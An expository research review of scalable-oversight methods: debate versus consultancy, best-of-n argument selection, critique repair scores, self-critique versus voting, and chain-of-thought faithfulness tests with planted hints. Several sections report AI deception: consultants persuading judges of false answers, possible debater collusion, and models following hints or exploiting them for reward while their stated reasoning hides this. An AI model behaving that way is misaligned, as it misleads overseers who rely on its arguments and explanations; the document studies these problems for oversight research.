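A win rate averaged over both sides can't show whether selection helps the truth. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one for defending correct answers (E_C) and one for defending incorrect answers (E_I). When a model debates a copy of itself, these ratings predict that the judge will be right with probability

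accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_C − E_I) / 400))

Accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Suppose selection raises a model's rating from 100 to 200 on the correct side and from 0 to 50 on the incorrect side. Its arguments for the incorrect side have become more persuasive, but the gap has grown from 100 points to 150, so accuracy rises from 64% to 70%.

In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct side, and the more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage there. When the researchers had models debate copies of themselves on 400 new questions, judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Differences between the underlying models account for much of the variation in persuasiveness, but accuracy also rose with best-of-n selection when analyzed separately. The relationship was weaker when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments instead of GPT-4-Turbo, the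 judge.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. As n grew, consultants became more persuasive, but more so when arguing for the incorrect answer, and judge accuracy fell. For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of consultants arguing for the correct answer and 50% of those arguing for the incorrect one, for an average accuracy of 70%. If selection raises these figures to 92% and 60%, accuracy falls to 66%, because the judge now rejects only 40% of the consultants arguing for the incorrect answer.

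With best-of-16 selection, judges chose the right answer this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

### What human judges add

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 paid judges, who gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. The 60% figure without help comes from a separate test with 480 judgements on 24 questions. Human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and being able to question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. The most common cause of errors after a debate, present in 67% of them, was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had picked poor quotations. More samples would help with these errors only if one of them quoted the decisive passage and the selector, which had not read the story, recognised its value. In consultancy,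 74% of errors involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

The human results do not show that selection itself helped. Before the final test, Khan and colleagues ran several smaller experiments with GPT-4 debaters, the first without selection. Human accuracy in debates without questioning was between 86% and 92% in all of them, and the 88% reached with best-of-16 falls within that range. The questions and the versions of GPT-4 also changed between experiments, which could hide a small benefit. Judges were less accurate on debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but those are different models, and both also used selection. Human judges were similarly accurate with both, although the two models' ratings from model judges differed widely, which suggests that people and models find different arguments persuasive.

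Pooling several human judgements of the same question had a clearer effect. It raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% when the researchers weighted votes by confidence. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so pooling may have corrected for careless reading, weak debating or both. With model judges, taking the majority of three votes raised debate accuracy by four percentage points, and more votes brought no further gain. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered accuracy, presumably because a misleading argument that nobody rebuts pushes most votes toward the same wrong answer.

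### Are true criticisms easier to support?

The argument that selection favours truth is that the debater with the correct answer has better evidence to quote. That debater can usually find a supporting passage, and drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one of them quotes it well. A debater with the wrong answer has to rely on ambiguous or incomplete quotations, and its opponent can quote what it left out. Selection would then improve both debaters' arguments but help the correct side more.

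However, the selector favours whatever the judge will believe, so over-optimising it would make deception more effective. The false side may have more room to improve. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of 16 candidate arguments varied more on the incorrect side, where there were more poor arguments to discard. On the correct side, a typical argument may already convince the judge, as both arguments about Gorb did.

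Selection did make false answers harder to reject in consultancy, which supports this objection. The debate results suggest that an opponent who also benefits from selection can more than compensate, but this depends on both sides having similar resources. In the earlier Elo example, if only the incorrect side used selection, the gap would shrink from 100 points to 50 and accuracy would fall from 64% to 57%.

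Part of the advantage may come from the models' training rather than the evidence. Models trained on human ratings tend to concede when defending a false answer, which makes the judge's task easier. Khan and colleagues tried to reduce this by using tempting wrong answers and revising their prompts, but any remaining reluctance would make truth look easier to defend than it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue most persuasively for positions they believe. That supports the idea that lying is harder, but a model that believes a wrong answer would have the same advantage when defending it. This problem matters less for QuALITY, where the debaters can look up the answer, than for questions that models often get wrong.

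The quotation checks also made a large difference. Judge accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy when the models could argue but not quote. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the debaters' prose helped the incorrect side on balance. Khan and colleagues kept the prose because it is more natural for human readers. They expect useful debates in other fields to need evidence that a judge can check, such as experimental data or the output of a simulator.

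### Stronger models, with nothing hidden from the judge

Hiding the story makes the judge depend on the debaters, but people supervising a model can often see the same material as the model and understand it less well. Khan and colleagues had tried debates without hidden information, which did worse than a single model on nine of ten benchmarks.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with stronger debaters. They took 620 expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them correct, and asked a much weaker model to judge. After a debate, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the same two models argued for their answers without reading each other's arguments, the judge was right 57.0% of the time. Debate did better than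 this independent advice in only 4 of the 12 combinations of models and datasets.

This comparison also makes it less clear what caused the earlier gains. In Khan and colleagues' consultancy, the judge heard only one side, so debate could have done better because its judge heard evidence for both answers, even if the debaters' attacks on each other contributed little. Jiang and colleagues' weak judges did worse on average when they saw the attacks than when they just heard both cases.

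*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports better results from a different format, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic chooses whether to object. The judge sees the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

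In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Objections in these tasks can be easy to check, for example by running the program on an input that should break it. If the judge does check them, this serves the same purpose as the verified quotations.

Results vary even among strong judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Results were more favourable in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where debate beat consultancy on disputed factual claims for all five types of judge tested.

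Jiang and colleagues' debates and the proposer-critic experiments did not select arguments for persuasiveness, so they test debate itself, not the effect of a larger n. The closest recent evidence on optimising for persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which analysed 91,000 conversations in which models tried to change people's political views with no opponent. The models were most persuasive when they supplied many factual claims, but training that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, as we would expect from consultancy.

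A second model in the debate does not guarantee real opposition, either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Best-of-n could then favour false arguments on both sides, because it would still select only for what the judge believes.

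## Choosing critiques by whether they repair the answer

A false argument can persuade a judge, but it is less likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers can therefore score a critique without judging its text at all. They give a model the question, the flawed answer and the critique, have it revise the answer several times, and count the correct revisions. If m of n revisions are correct,

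repair score = m / n

In OpenAI's 2022 refinement experiment, a model also rewrote answers to address critiques, but each critique was chosen by its helpfulness score before any rewriting.

### Two critiques, eight revisions each

In the circus problem, the wrong answer was $3.12 and the right answer is $5. Suppose a model revises the wrong answer eight times after reading the pricing critique, which says that children pay half price, and eight times after reading the division critique, which falsely claims that $50 divided by 8 is $6.50.

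| Critique | Revisions that give $5 | Revisions that give $3.25 | Other answers | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Division | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

This method selects the pricing critique without anyone having to check the division critique's claim about $6.50. In five revisions, the model accepted that claim and halved $6.50 to get $3.25. In the two that reached $5, it presumably ignored the division critique and solved the problem afresh. A useful control is to have the model revise the answer with no critique. If two of eight revisions are then correct, the division critique contributed nothing and the pricing critique raised the share of correct revisions by 0.5.

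The repair score also avoids the nitpicking that weakened OpenAI's helpfulness score. The rounding critique is true, but it would score poorly because restoring the lost digit gives $3.125, which is still wrong.

Eight revisions give only a rough estimate of a critique's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so a critique that repairs the answer in five of eight revisions may be no better than one that repairs it in four.

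### What a correct revision can hide

The method requires a way to check the revised answer, so in practice it is mostly limited to building training data and rewarding critics during training, because someone who already knows the right answer hardly needs a critique. Even in mathematics, the check usually covers only the final number. A critique that correctly identifies bad reasoning behind a correct number gets no credit, because it can't improve the result.

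For open-ended writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) replaces the answer check with a judge model. In one version, the judge compares the revision with the original, without seeing the critique, and gives 1 if it is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. In another, the judge also reads the critique and considers whether it identified a real weakness and whether the revision addressed it. Using a judge extends the method to more tasks, but it relies on fallible judgement of text, which the repair score avoids.

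A critique can also succeed by giving away the answer. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, give an example in which the task is to count the positive integers x for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20. The original answer was 5. The critique correctly pointed out that the solution had changed 20 to 16, then added that "the correct count is 2". The revision corrected the inequality and answered 2, but the model could have copied that answer from the critique's last line. A high repair score would not show whether the model had used the correction or copied the answer.

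A revised answer may be correct despite a bad critique, either because the reviser is capable or because the original answer was already right. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that checking only the final answer does not distinguish a corrected error from an answer that was correct all along, or a problem that was too hard for the model from a correct answer that it abandoned under criticism. *ReCrit* therefore assigns separate rewards to the four combinations of right and wrong answers before and after the critique.

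### Filtering critiques for training

Xi and colleagues used repair scores to clean a training set. They collected flawed solutions, mainly from Llama3-8B, to problems from GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems. They produced these solutions by sampling repeatedly, raising the temperature partway through a correct solution, or telling the model to insert a mistake. GPT-4o then wrote critiques of the individual steps. It had a reference solution to compare with each flawed one, which helped it find the error but also made it easier to leak the answer.

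The actor, the model that used the critiques, revised each solution ten times. Xi and colleagues kept a critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct, or at least four of the ten. They rejected a looser rule that required only one correct revision, partly because the actor might ignore a poor critique and reach the right answer from its own knowledge.

A calculation supports this choice. If the actor corrects an answer 10% of the time regardless of the critique, the looser rule lets through 65% of useless critiques and the stricter rule about 1%. But if the actor succeeds 40% of the time without help, even the stricter rule lets through 62% of useless critiques. A fixed threshold therefore works only when the actor would usually fail on its own.

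The final set contained 76,321 critiques. Crowdworkers checked random samples and judged 1.2% to be low quality. Xi and colleagues then trained critics on this set and had an actor based on Llama3-8B revise its answers in response to their critiques. They used greedy decoding for all results.

| Critic | Actor's accuracy on GSM8K | Actor's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 17.2% |
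| Trained critic, 8 billion parameters | 63.3% | 24.3% |
| Trained critic, 70 billion parameters | 76.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 40.0% |

Some of this improvement may come from critics that solve the problem themselves and pass on the answer, as in the printed example. The trained critics also learned from GPT-4o, so the results in the table reflect the whole procedure, not just the filter.

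### Rewarding a critic for successful revisions

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, made the repair score part of a reward. Their method, SCOP, trains one model to solve a problem, criticise its own solution and correct it. The model samples several corrections after each critique, and the critique's reward is

R = m / n + h

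where h is −1 if the critique is a "hallucination" and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, the rule doesn't check whether the reported flaw exists. A critique counts as a hallucination if it finds fault with a solution whose answer is right, or finds no fault with one whose answer is wrong.

On the circus problem, the pricing critique would get a reward of 0.75 and the division critique 0.25. A critique that called the wrong answer correct would get 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, assuming two of its eight revisions still came out right. The division critique reports an error that isn't there, but it avoids the penalty because the answer it criticises is wrong. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which checks the reported errors, would multiply the division critique's reward by zero.

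On four mathematics tests with greedy decoding, SCOP averaged 68.8% with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 78.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, which is 5.4 and 3.7 points higher than the best competing training method. Removing the critique reward lowered the averages by 4.6 and 5.2 points, so this reward appears to explain most or all of the lead. In a breakdown of the Qwen model's results, revision changed 11.7% of all answers from wrong to right, but it also changed 6.4% from right to wrong.

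Sampling more critiques during training helped more than sampling more corrections to measure each critique more precisely. The Qwen model averaged 78.0% with four critiques per solution and four corrections per critique. Using sixteen corrections per critique raised the average to 78.3%, while using sixteen critiques per solution raised it to 81.1%. Xi and colleagues made a similar comparison when they used critiques to generate training data for the actor. With their largest sampling budget, varied critiques did better than repeated revisions on GSM8K (75.4% against 73.8%) but not on MATH (31.3% against 31.6%).

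Selection after training helped much less. When Bao and colleagues sampled eight critiques and filtered them by agreement, each model's average accuracy was only about 0.6 points higher than with a single greedy pass. This is one of the few direct comparisons between selected critiques and a greedy baseline, and it suggests that a critic trained with many samples may gain little from more sampling after training.

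SCOP began with about 60,000 critiques for which at least six of eight revisions were correct, a stricter filter than Xi and colleagues used. However, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote these revisions, and it was about ten times the size of the models being trained. A critique could pass because the large model knew how to fix the solution, even if a smaller model could not have used the advice.

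Several other methods reward the critic both for correct verdicts and for critiques that lead to successful revisions. *Critique-RL* found that rewarding revision alone made critics too cautious or too aggressive. It first trains the critic only to tell right answers from wrong ones, then adds a reward for correct revisions while still rewarding correct verdicts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reports gains of 9.0% on tasks like those in training and 5.7% on others. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both, and reports that its critics could identify the faulty step in a solution even though no training label had marked it. This suggests that learning to repair answers can also teach a model to locate errors.

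*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text. To discourage generic advice, it treats feedback that produces no observable improvement as neutral. Li and colleagues used repair as a final test of EnGRICH, the system trained on human critiques. They had two models that received no further training revise their answers to mathematics, programming and open-ended problems. They compared the full process of sampling, selecting and editing with a direct answer, so any improvement could come from the extra attempts as well as from the critiques.

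### Critique or another attempt?

That problem affects much of the evidence for critique and revision. Three rounds of self-critique use about five times as many tokens as a single answer. The model could instead use those tokens to answer the question five times and take the most common answer. If this works better, the gain from critiques over a single answer is not a reason to use them.

In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues showed that models often did worse after trying to correct themselves without knowing whether their answer was right. They also found that reported gains often depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and revision fixes a fifth of its wrong answers but spoils a fifth of its right ones. Accuracy falls to 56%.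 If the experimenter stops the revision whenever an answer is right, only the fixes count and accuracy appears to rise to 68%.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, controlled for both problems by withholding the correct answers from every method and comparing each method with repeated sampling at the same number of generated tokens. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The seven methods included ordinary step-by-step reasoning, planning before answering, debate between copies of a model, and several forms of self-inspection. For the baseline, Mirzaei sampled 16 answers to each question and calculated the accuracy of a majority vote among different numbers of them.

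Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model, which left 36 comparisons with voting. No method was reliably better than voting, and ten results were reliably worse, all from methods in which the model inspects its own output. Only two of those ten remained significant after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons, but all 18 comparisons involving self-inspection favoured voting.

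Self-Refine is the closest test of critique and revision. The model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, using greedy decoding throughout.

| Model and test | One greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote with the same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
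| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Three rounds of self-critique gave exactly the same accuracy as a single greedy answer in five of the six cases. The model either rarely changed its answers or spoiled as many as it fixed. In the sixth case, self-critique lowered accuracy.

Reflexion, another of the methods, has the model judge its answer and retry only if it thinks the answer is wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried. Its scores looked respectable only because it had in effect given a single answer, which used few tokens. When Mirzaei forced it to reflect and retry three times, it did worse than voting with the same number of tokens.

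In a further test, each model read eight of its own answers and picked the best, and Mirzaei compared its pick with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer was 5 to 17 points more accurate than the pick for the two smaller models, and 1 to 2 points more accurate for the largest, a difference that could be chance. The smallest model picked the first answer about three quarters of the time. The models were choosing between answers, not critiques, but the selector's accuracy limits both kinds of choice.

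The results are less certain for the largest model. Mirzaei capped each response at 1,024 tokens and counted the solutions this cut off as wrong. Among the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished, the 7-billion-parameter model's own choice beat the equal-compute vote by 2.7 points. Self-Refine was still 4.5 points behind, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Weak critics and stronger models

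Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, report much better results when the critique comes from another, weaker model. A strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. They compared up to 16 of these chains with the same number of direct answers. They paired Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic from the same family, and Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

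With 16 chains, the weak critic raised Phi-4's score from 83.8% to 90.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Phi-4's score also rose from 77.8% to 90.8% on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions. Qwen3-8B improved from 86.7% to 90.0% on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a difference of two problems.

These figures are compatible with Mirzaei's because the two studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the final answers was right, which measures pool coverage, while Mirzaei measured the accuracy of the one answer that each method returned. On a multiple-choice test, critiques can raise coverage just by making the model's guesses more varied.

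The budgets also differ, because each chain contains two outputs from the strong model and one from the critic. A fairer comparison would set one chain against at least two direct answers. The published figures allow a rough version of this comparison that does not count the critiques toward the budget.

| Chains with a critique | Direct answers | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
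| 1 | 2 | 52.0% against 62.1% | 72.1% against 68.0% | 75.0% against 81.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.7% against 74.8% | 79.7% against 72.3% | 81.7% against 81.7% |
| 4 | 8 | 77.3% against 81.3% | 84.6% against 75.5% | 81.7% against 83.3% |
| 8 | 16 | 86.4% against 83.8% | 88.1% against 77.8% | 85.0% against 86.7% |

(The first figure in each pair is for chains with a critique.)

Most of the advantage disappears on the science and mathematics questions, though critiques move ahead on GPQA Diamond at the largest budget. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because it ignores correct first answers that the revision spoiled. On IFEval, critiques win at every budget. This fits Mirzaei's point about the limits of the equal-cost test. Voting needs answers that match exactly, which free-text answers rarely do, so voting is weaker on open-ended tasks and self-criticism may well win there.

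The content of the critiques may not explain all of the gain on IFEval. Jin and colleagues also took one critique from the pool and applied it to every first answer. For the "worst" version, they looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even these critiques gave better results than direct answers on IFEval, with 88.0% against 77.8% at the largest budget. A second look at the instructions may therefore help regardless of the critique's content, but the comparison did not include a revision without a critique as a control.

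The "best" version directly tests choosing critiques by repair. It used a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, if the pool contained one. On GPQA Diamond with 16 chains, applying this critique to all the first answers gave a score of 92.4%, compared with 87.4% for a random critique and 83.3% for the worst. Jin and colleagues infer that good critiques offer guidance that also helps with other attempts at the same question. They may be right, but a critique that names the right option would also help with every attempt. This selector also needs the correct answers, so a user could not apply it to a new question.

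In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct and the critique met a rubric for relevance and usefulness. They added the rubric because a revision can succeed after a vague or irrelevant critique. They then trained the strong model to answer without the critique as it would have with it. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

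Xi and colleagues provide the other evidence for outside critics, and they did compare critiques with voting at what they call the same computation budget. Their trained critic improved on voting by 12.4% on GSM8K and 14.8% on MATH. Its training probably explains much of the difference from Mirzaei's results, since the critic had learned from GPT-4o, while Mirzaei's models were not trained to critique.

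Xi and colleagues' baseline was also unusually weak. A vote over five of the actor's answers scored 54.5% on GSM8K, slightly below a single greedy answer, whereas voting over 16 answers raised accuracy by 3 to 14 points in Mirzaei's tests. Even so, a critic with 3 billion parameters helped actors with up to 14 billion on MATH, so a critic can be smaller than the model it critiques. It made little difference to the larger actors on the easier GSM8K problems.

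Size alone may not make self-criticism worthwhile. When choosing among eight answers, Mirzaei's larger models trailed the majority vote by less, mainly because they agreed with it more often. When the largest model disagreed with the majority and exactly one of them was right, the model was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than 50% of these cases to beat the vote, but both percentages come from very few questions. Mirzaei did not test frontier models. The olympiad experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro revised its proofs used a much stronger model, but the revision loop used about eight times as many tokens as the single solution it beat.

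## Choosing explanations for faithfulness

A critique that helps fix an answer may still be unfaithful, misstating why the model rejected the answer. Sampling several critiques could help, but only if some of them state the real cause and a selector can identify those.

### Changing the input and watching the answer

Researchers can rarely observe the cause of an answer directly, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and check whether the answer moves. One version starts from a factor that the explanation names. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the sentence "I hate waking up early":

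1. The model classifies the sentence as negative.
2. Asked for the most important word, it names "hate".
3. The tester replaces "hate" with a marker that blanks it out and asks for the classification again in a new session.
4. If the answer changes, the explanation passes.

Another version looks for factors that the explanation omits. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and keep the cases where the model's answer changes. The explanation of the new answer passes if it contains the inserted word.

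Suppose the model is asked whether "A man plays guitar on stage" implies "A man performs for a crowd", and says yes. The tester changes the second sentence to "A man performs for a hostile crowd", and the model now says no. If it explains that a man on stage may have no audience, the explanation sounds reasonable but fails the test, because it doesn't mention "hostile", the only word the tester added.

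Both tests can give wrong results. Blanking out "hate" in "I hate this awful weather" leaves "awful", so the answer stays negative and an explanation that cites "hate" fails, even if that word contributed to the answer. The inserted-word test can pass an explanation that repeats the word without giving it as a reason.

### Planting a hint

Tests of reasoning models usually plant a stronger influence:

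1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The tester asks again, adding a hint that points to a particular option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The tester keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A judge checks whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

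The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the study found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so length is a poor sign of openness.

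Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that each pointed to a wrong answer. Across the five kinds that add text to the prompt, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

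These higher figures don't establish that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

How faithfulness is judged also matters a great deal. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a pipeline that first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to three other models.

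| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

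The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor but give a separate argument for the same option as its reason. A selector for honest explanations would have to distinguish mentioning the hint from depending on it. Nobody checked the phrase search or Claude Sonnet 4's judgments against human labels.

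Which text the selector reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the thinking text (the chain of thought) and the visible answer separately for keywords related to the hint. Of 10,506 answers that followed a hint, 55.4% had a related keyword only in the thinking text, 32.4% in both texts, 0.5% only in the visible answer and 11.8% in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a related keyword in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 visible answers.

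A selector that used only the visible answers would therefore have missed most of the possible admissions, however many samples it had. But the prompt asked the model to select one option, so a brief reply might omit the hint because it omits all reasoning. Some keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation", are also common enough to appear for other reasons.

Models may recognise bad reasoning that they didn't admit to while writing it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined questions on which people had confirmed that a model took an illogical shortcut without saying so. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its own cases. This looks like the gap OpenAI found between detecting a flaw and describing it, but the model also flagged 40 of its other 56 questions, so the result may reflect over-flagging as much as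 recognition of the shortcuts.

### One answer to explain, or a new answer each time

Sampling means something different depending on when the model writes the explanation. If the answer y to a question x is already fixed, each sample is another explanation e of the same answer:

e ~ p(e | x, y)

A selector can reasonably compare these samples because they all describe the same event. But the model wrote them all after the answer, so none of them can have caused it.

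With chain-of-thought reasoning, the model samples the reasoning c and the answer together:

(c, y) ~ p(c, y | x)

The reasoning in a new sample may have influenced that sample's answer, but each sample is a separate computation. Suppose the first response picks C without mentioning the professor, and the seventeenth picks C because of the professor. The seventeenth response's reasoning explains its own answer, but it explains the first answer only if the professor influenced that one too.

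Keeping only the samples with the same answer doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that 20% of samples choose C without the hint and 60% choose it with the hint. If the hint never moves a sample away from C, about a third of the samples that choose C with the hint would have chosen it anyway. Their explanations may be accurate even though they don't mention the professor, and readers can't tell from the transcripts which samples these are.

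Researchers can instead study how the whole distribution of answers changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling a model's reasoning from different points to find where sentences encouraged by a hint shift the final answer. The method could distinguish one bad early step from a small bias that builds up without any mention of the hint. It explains a tendency across many runs, which is often what an overseer wants to know, but it doesn't show that the same explanation holds for any single run.

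### If one sample in twenty admits the hint

Suppose a model follows a hint and each sampled explanation has an independent 5% chance of admitting it. The chance that a pool of 32 contains at least one admission is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

The pool is therefore 16 times as likely as a single sample to contain an admission, but the selector determines whether an admission is returned. A selector that always identifies an admission and ranks it first returns one 81% of the time, while a random choice from the pool returns one 5% of the time, the same rate as a single sample.

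A selector that rewards plausibility may pick faithful explanations less often than a random choice would. "I chose C because the professor did" is a poor argument for C, so a scorer that prefers well-argued explanations will rank this admission below a made-up derivation. A single sample contains such an admission 5% of the time, but if the scorer always ranks admissions last, best-of-32 returns one only when all 32 samples contain one, which practically never happens. A majority vote on the stated reason would also discard the admission.

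As with repeated proof checks, this result is weaker when rates vary across questions. If every sampled explanation acknowledges using the hint on one question in twenty, and none does on the others, 32 samples do no better than one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how admissions accumulate in practice. They began with greedy decoding on three small models, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then drew 128 samples per question. If n of these gave the hinted answer and c of those n admitted the hint, the estimated chance of at least one admission among k samples is

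faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C counts combinations, as in the formula for proof checks.

Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 when the hint was a professor's opinion, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. If every question had the same admission rate, 0.9 would correspond to about 13% per sample. Drawing more samples had little effect on any of the three models when the hint was data attached to the question or black squares marking an option. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with more samples for all three kinds of hint, but most for the professor's opinion.

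Sampling more explanations can therefore reveal an influence that a single greedy explanation leaves out, though apparently only if the model sometimes mentions that influence. The exact rates are doubtful because the model that judged the explanations had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. It missed real admissions and also found false ones, which are a particular problem in large pools. A judge that wrongly found an admission in 5% of explanations would find at least one in 81% of pools of 32, even if the model never admitted anything.

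Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that their measure cherry-picks the few runs in which the model happens to be faithful. They reply that the score rises steadily with k, and that chance admissions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. The first reply is weak, because under their formula the score can never fall as k grows. The second works only if the model admits every kind of hint at a reasonable rate, because a hint that it almost never admits gives a flat curve whether or not the admissions are due to chance.

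### Revising an explanation of a fixed answer

Wang and Atanasova avoided the problem of changing computations by fixing the answer before asking for an explanation. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of reasoning questions. Each model explained its answer and then revised the explanation three times, using one of two kinds of feedback. One kind was the model's own criticism of its explanation, written in ordinary prose. The other was a list of the five input words that seemed most important to the answer, chosen either by the model itself or by a calculation based on its internal activity.

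They also tried selecting an explanation without revising it. The model wrote 20 explanations at temperature 1.0, and a program converted each into a vector and kept the explanation whose vector was closest to the average. The table shows how often the explanation omitted the inserted word that had changed the answer.

| Method | Explanations that omitted the word |
|---|---|
| One greedy explanation | 54.8% |
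| Most typical of 20 samples | 49.7% |
| Revision after written self-critique | 47.6% |
| Revision with important words named by the model | 37.2% |
| Revision with important words from the model's attention weights | 36.0% |

The most typical sampled explanation scored five percentage points higher than the greedy one, even though selecting for agreement could discard unusual admissions. The selection method did not check for the inserted word, so it can't have exploited the test directly. But the improvement might come from the higher sampling temperature rather than the selection.

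Written self-critique was only about two points better than this selection, while the word lists reduced omissions by a further ten points or more. Lists from the model and lists from its attention weights worked about equally well. That suggests the models could identify influential words when asked for them directly, even if their explanations had left them out.

Some of this improvement may come from how the test works. The test checks whether the explanation contains a word that was inserted into the input, and the feedback supplies five input words. In the dataset about whether one sentence implies another, inputs are roughly 22 words long after the insertion, so five words chosen at random would include the inserted one about 23% of the time. If the revised explanation repeated all five, this alone could account for roughly 10 of the 18 points by which the attention method improved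 results on that dataset. Feedback with five random input words would be a useful control.

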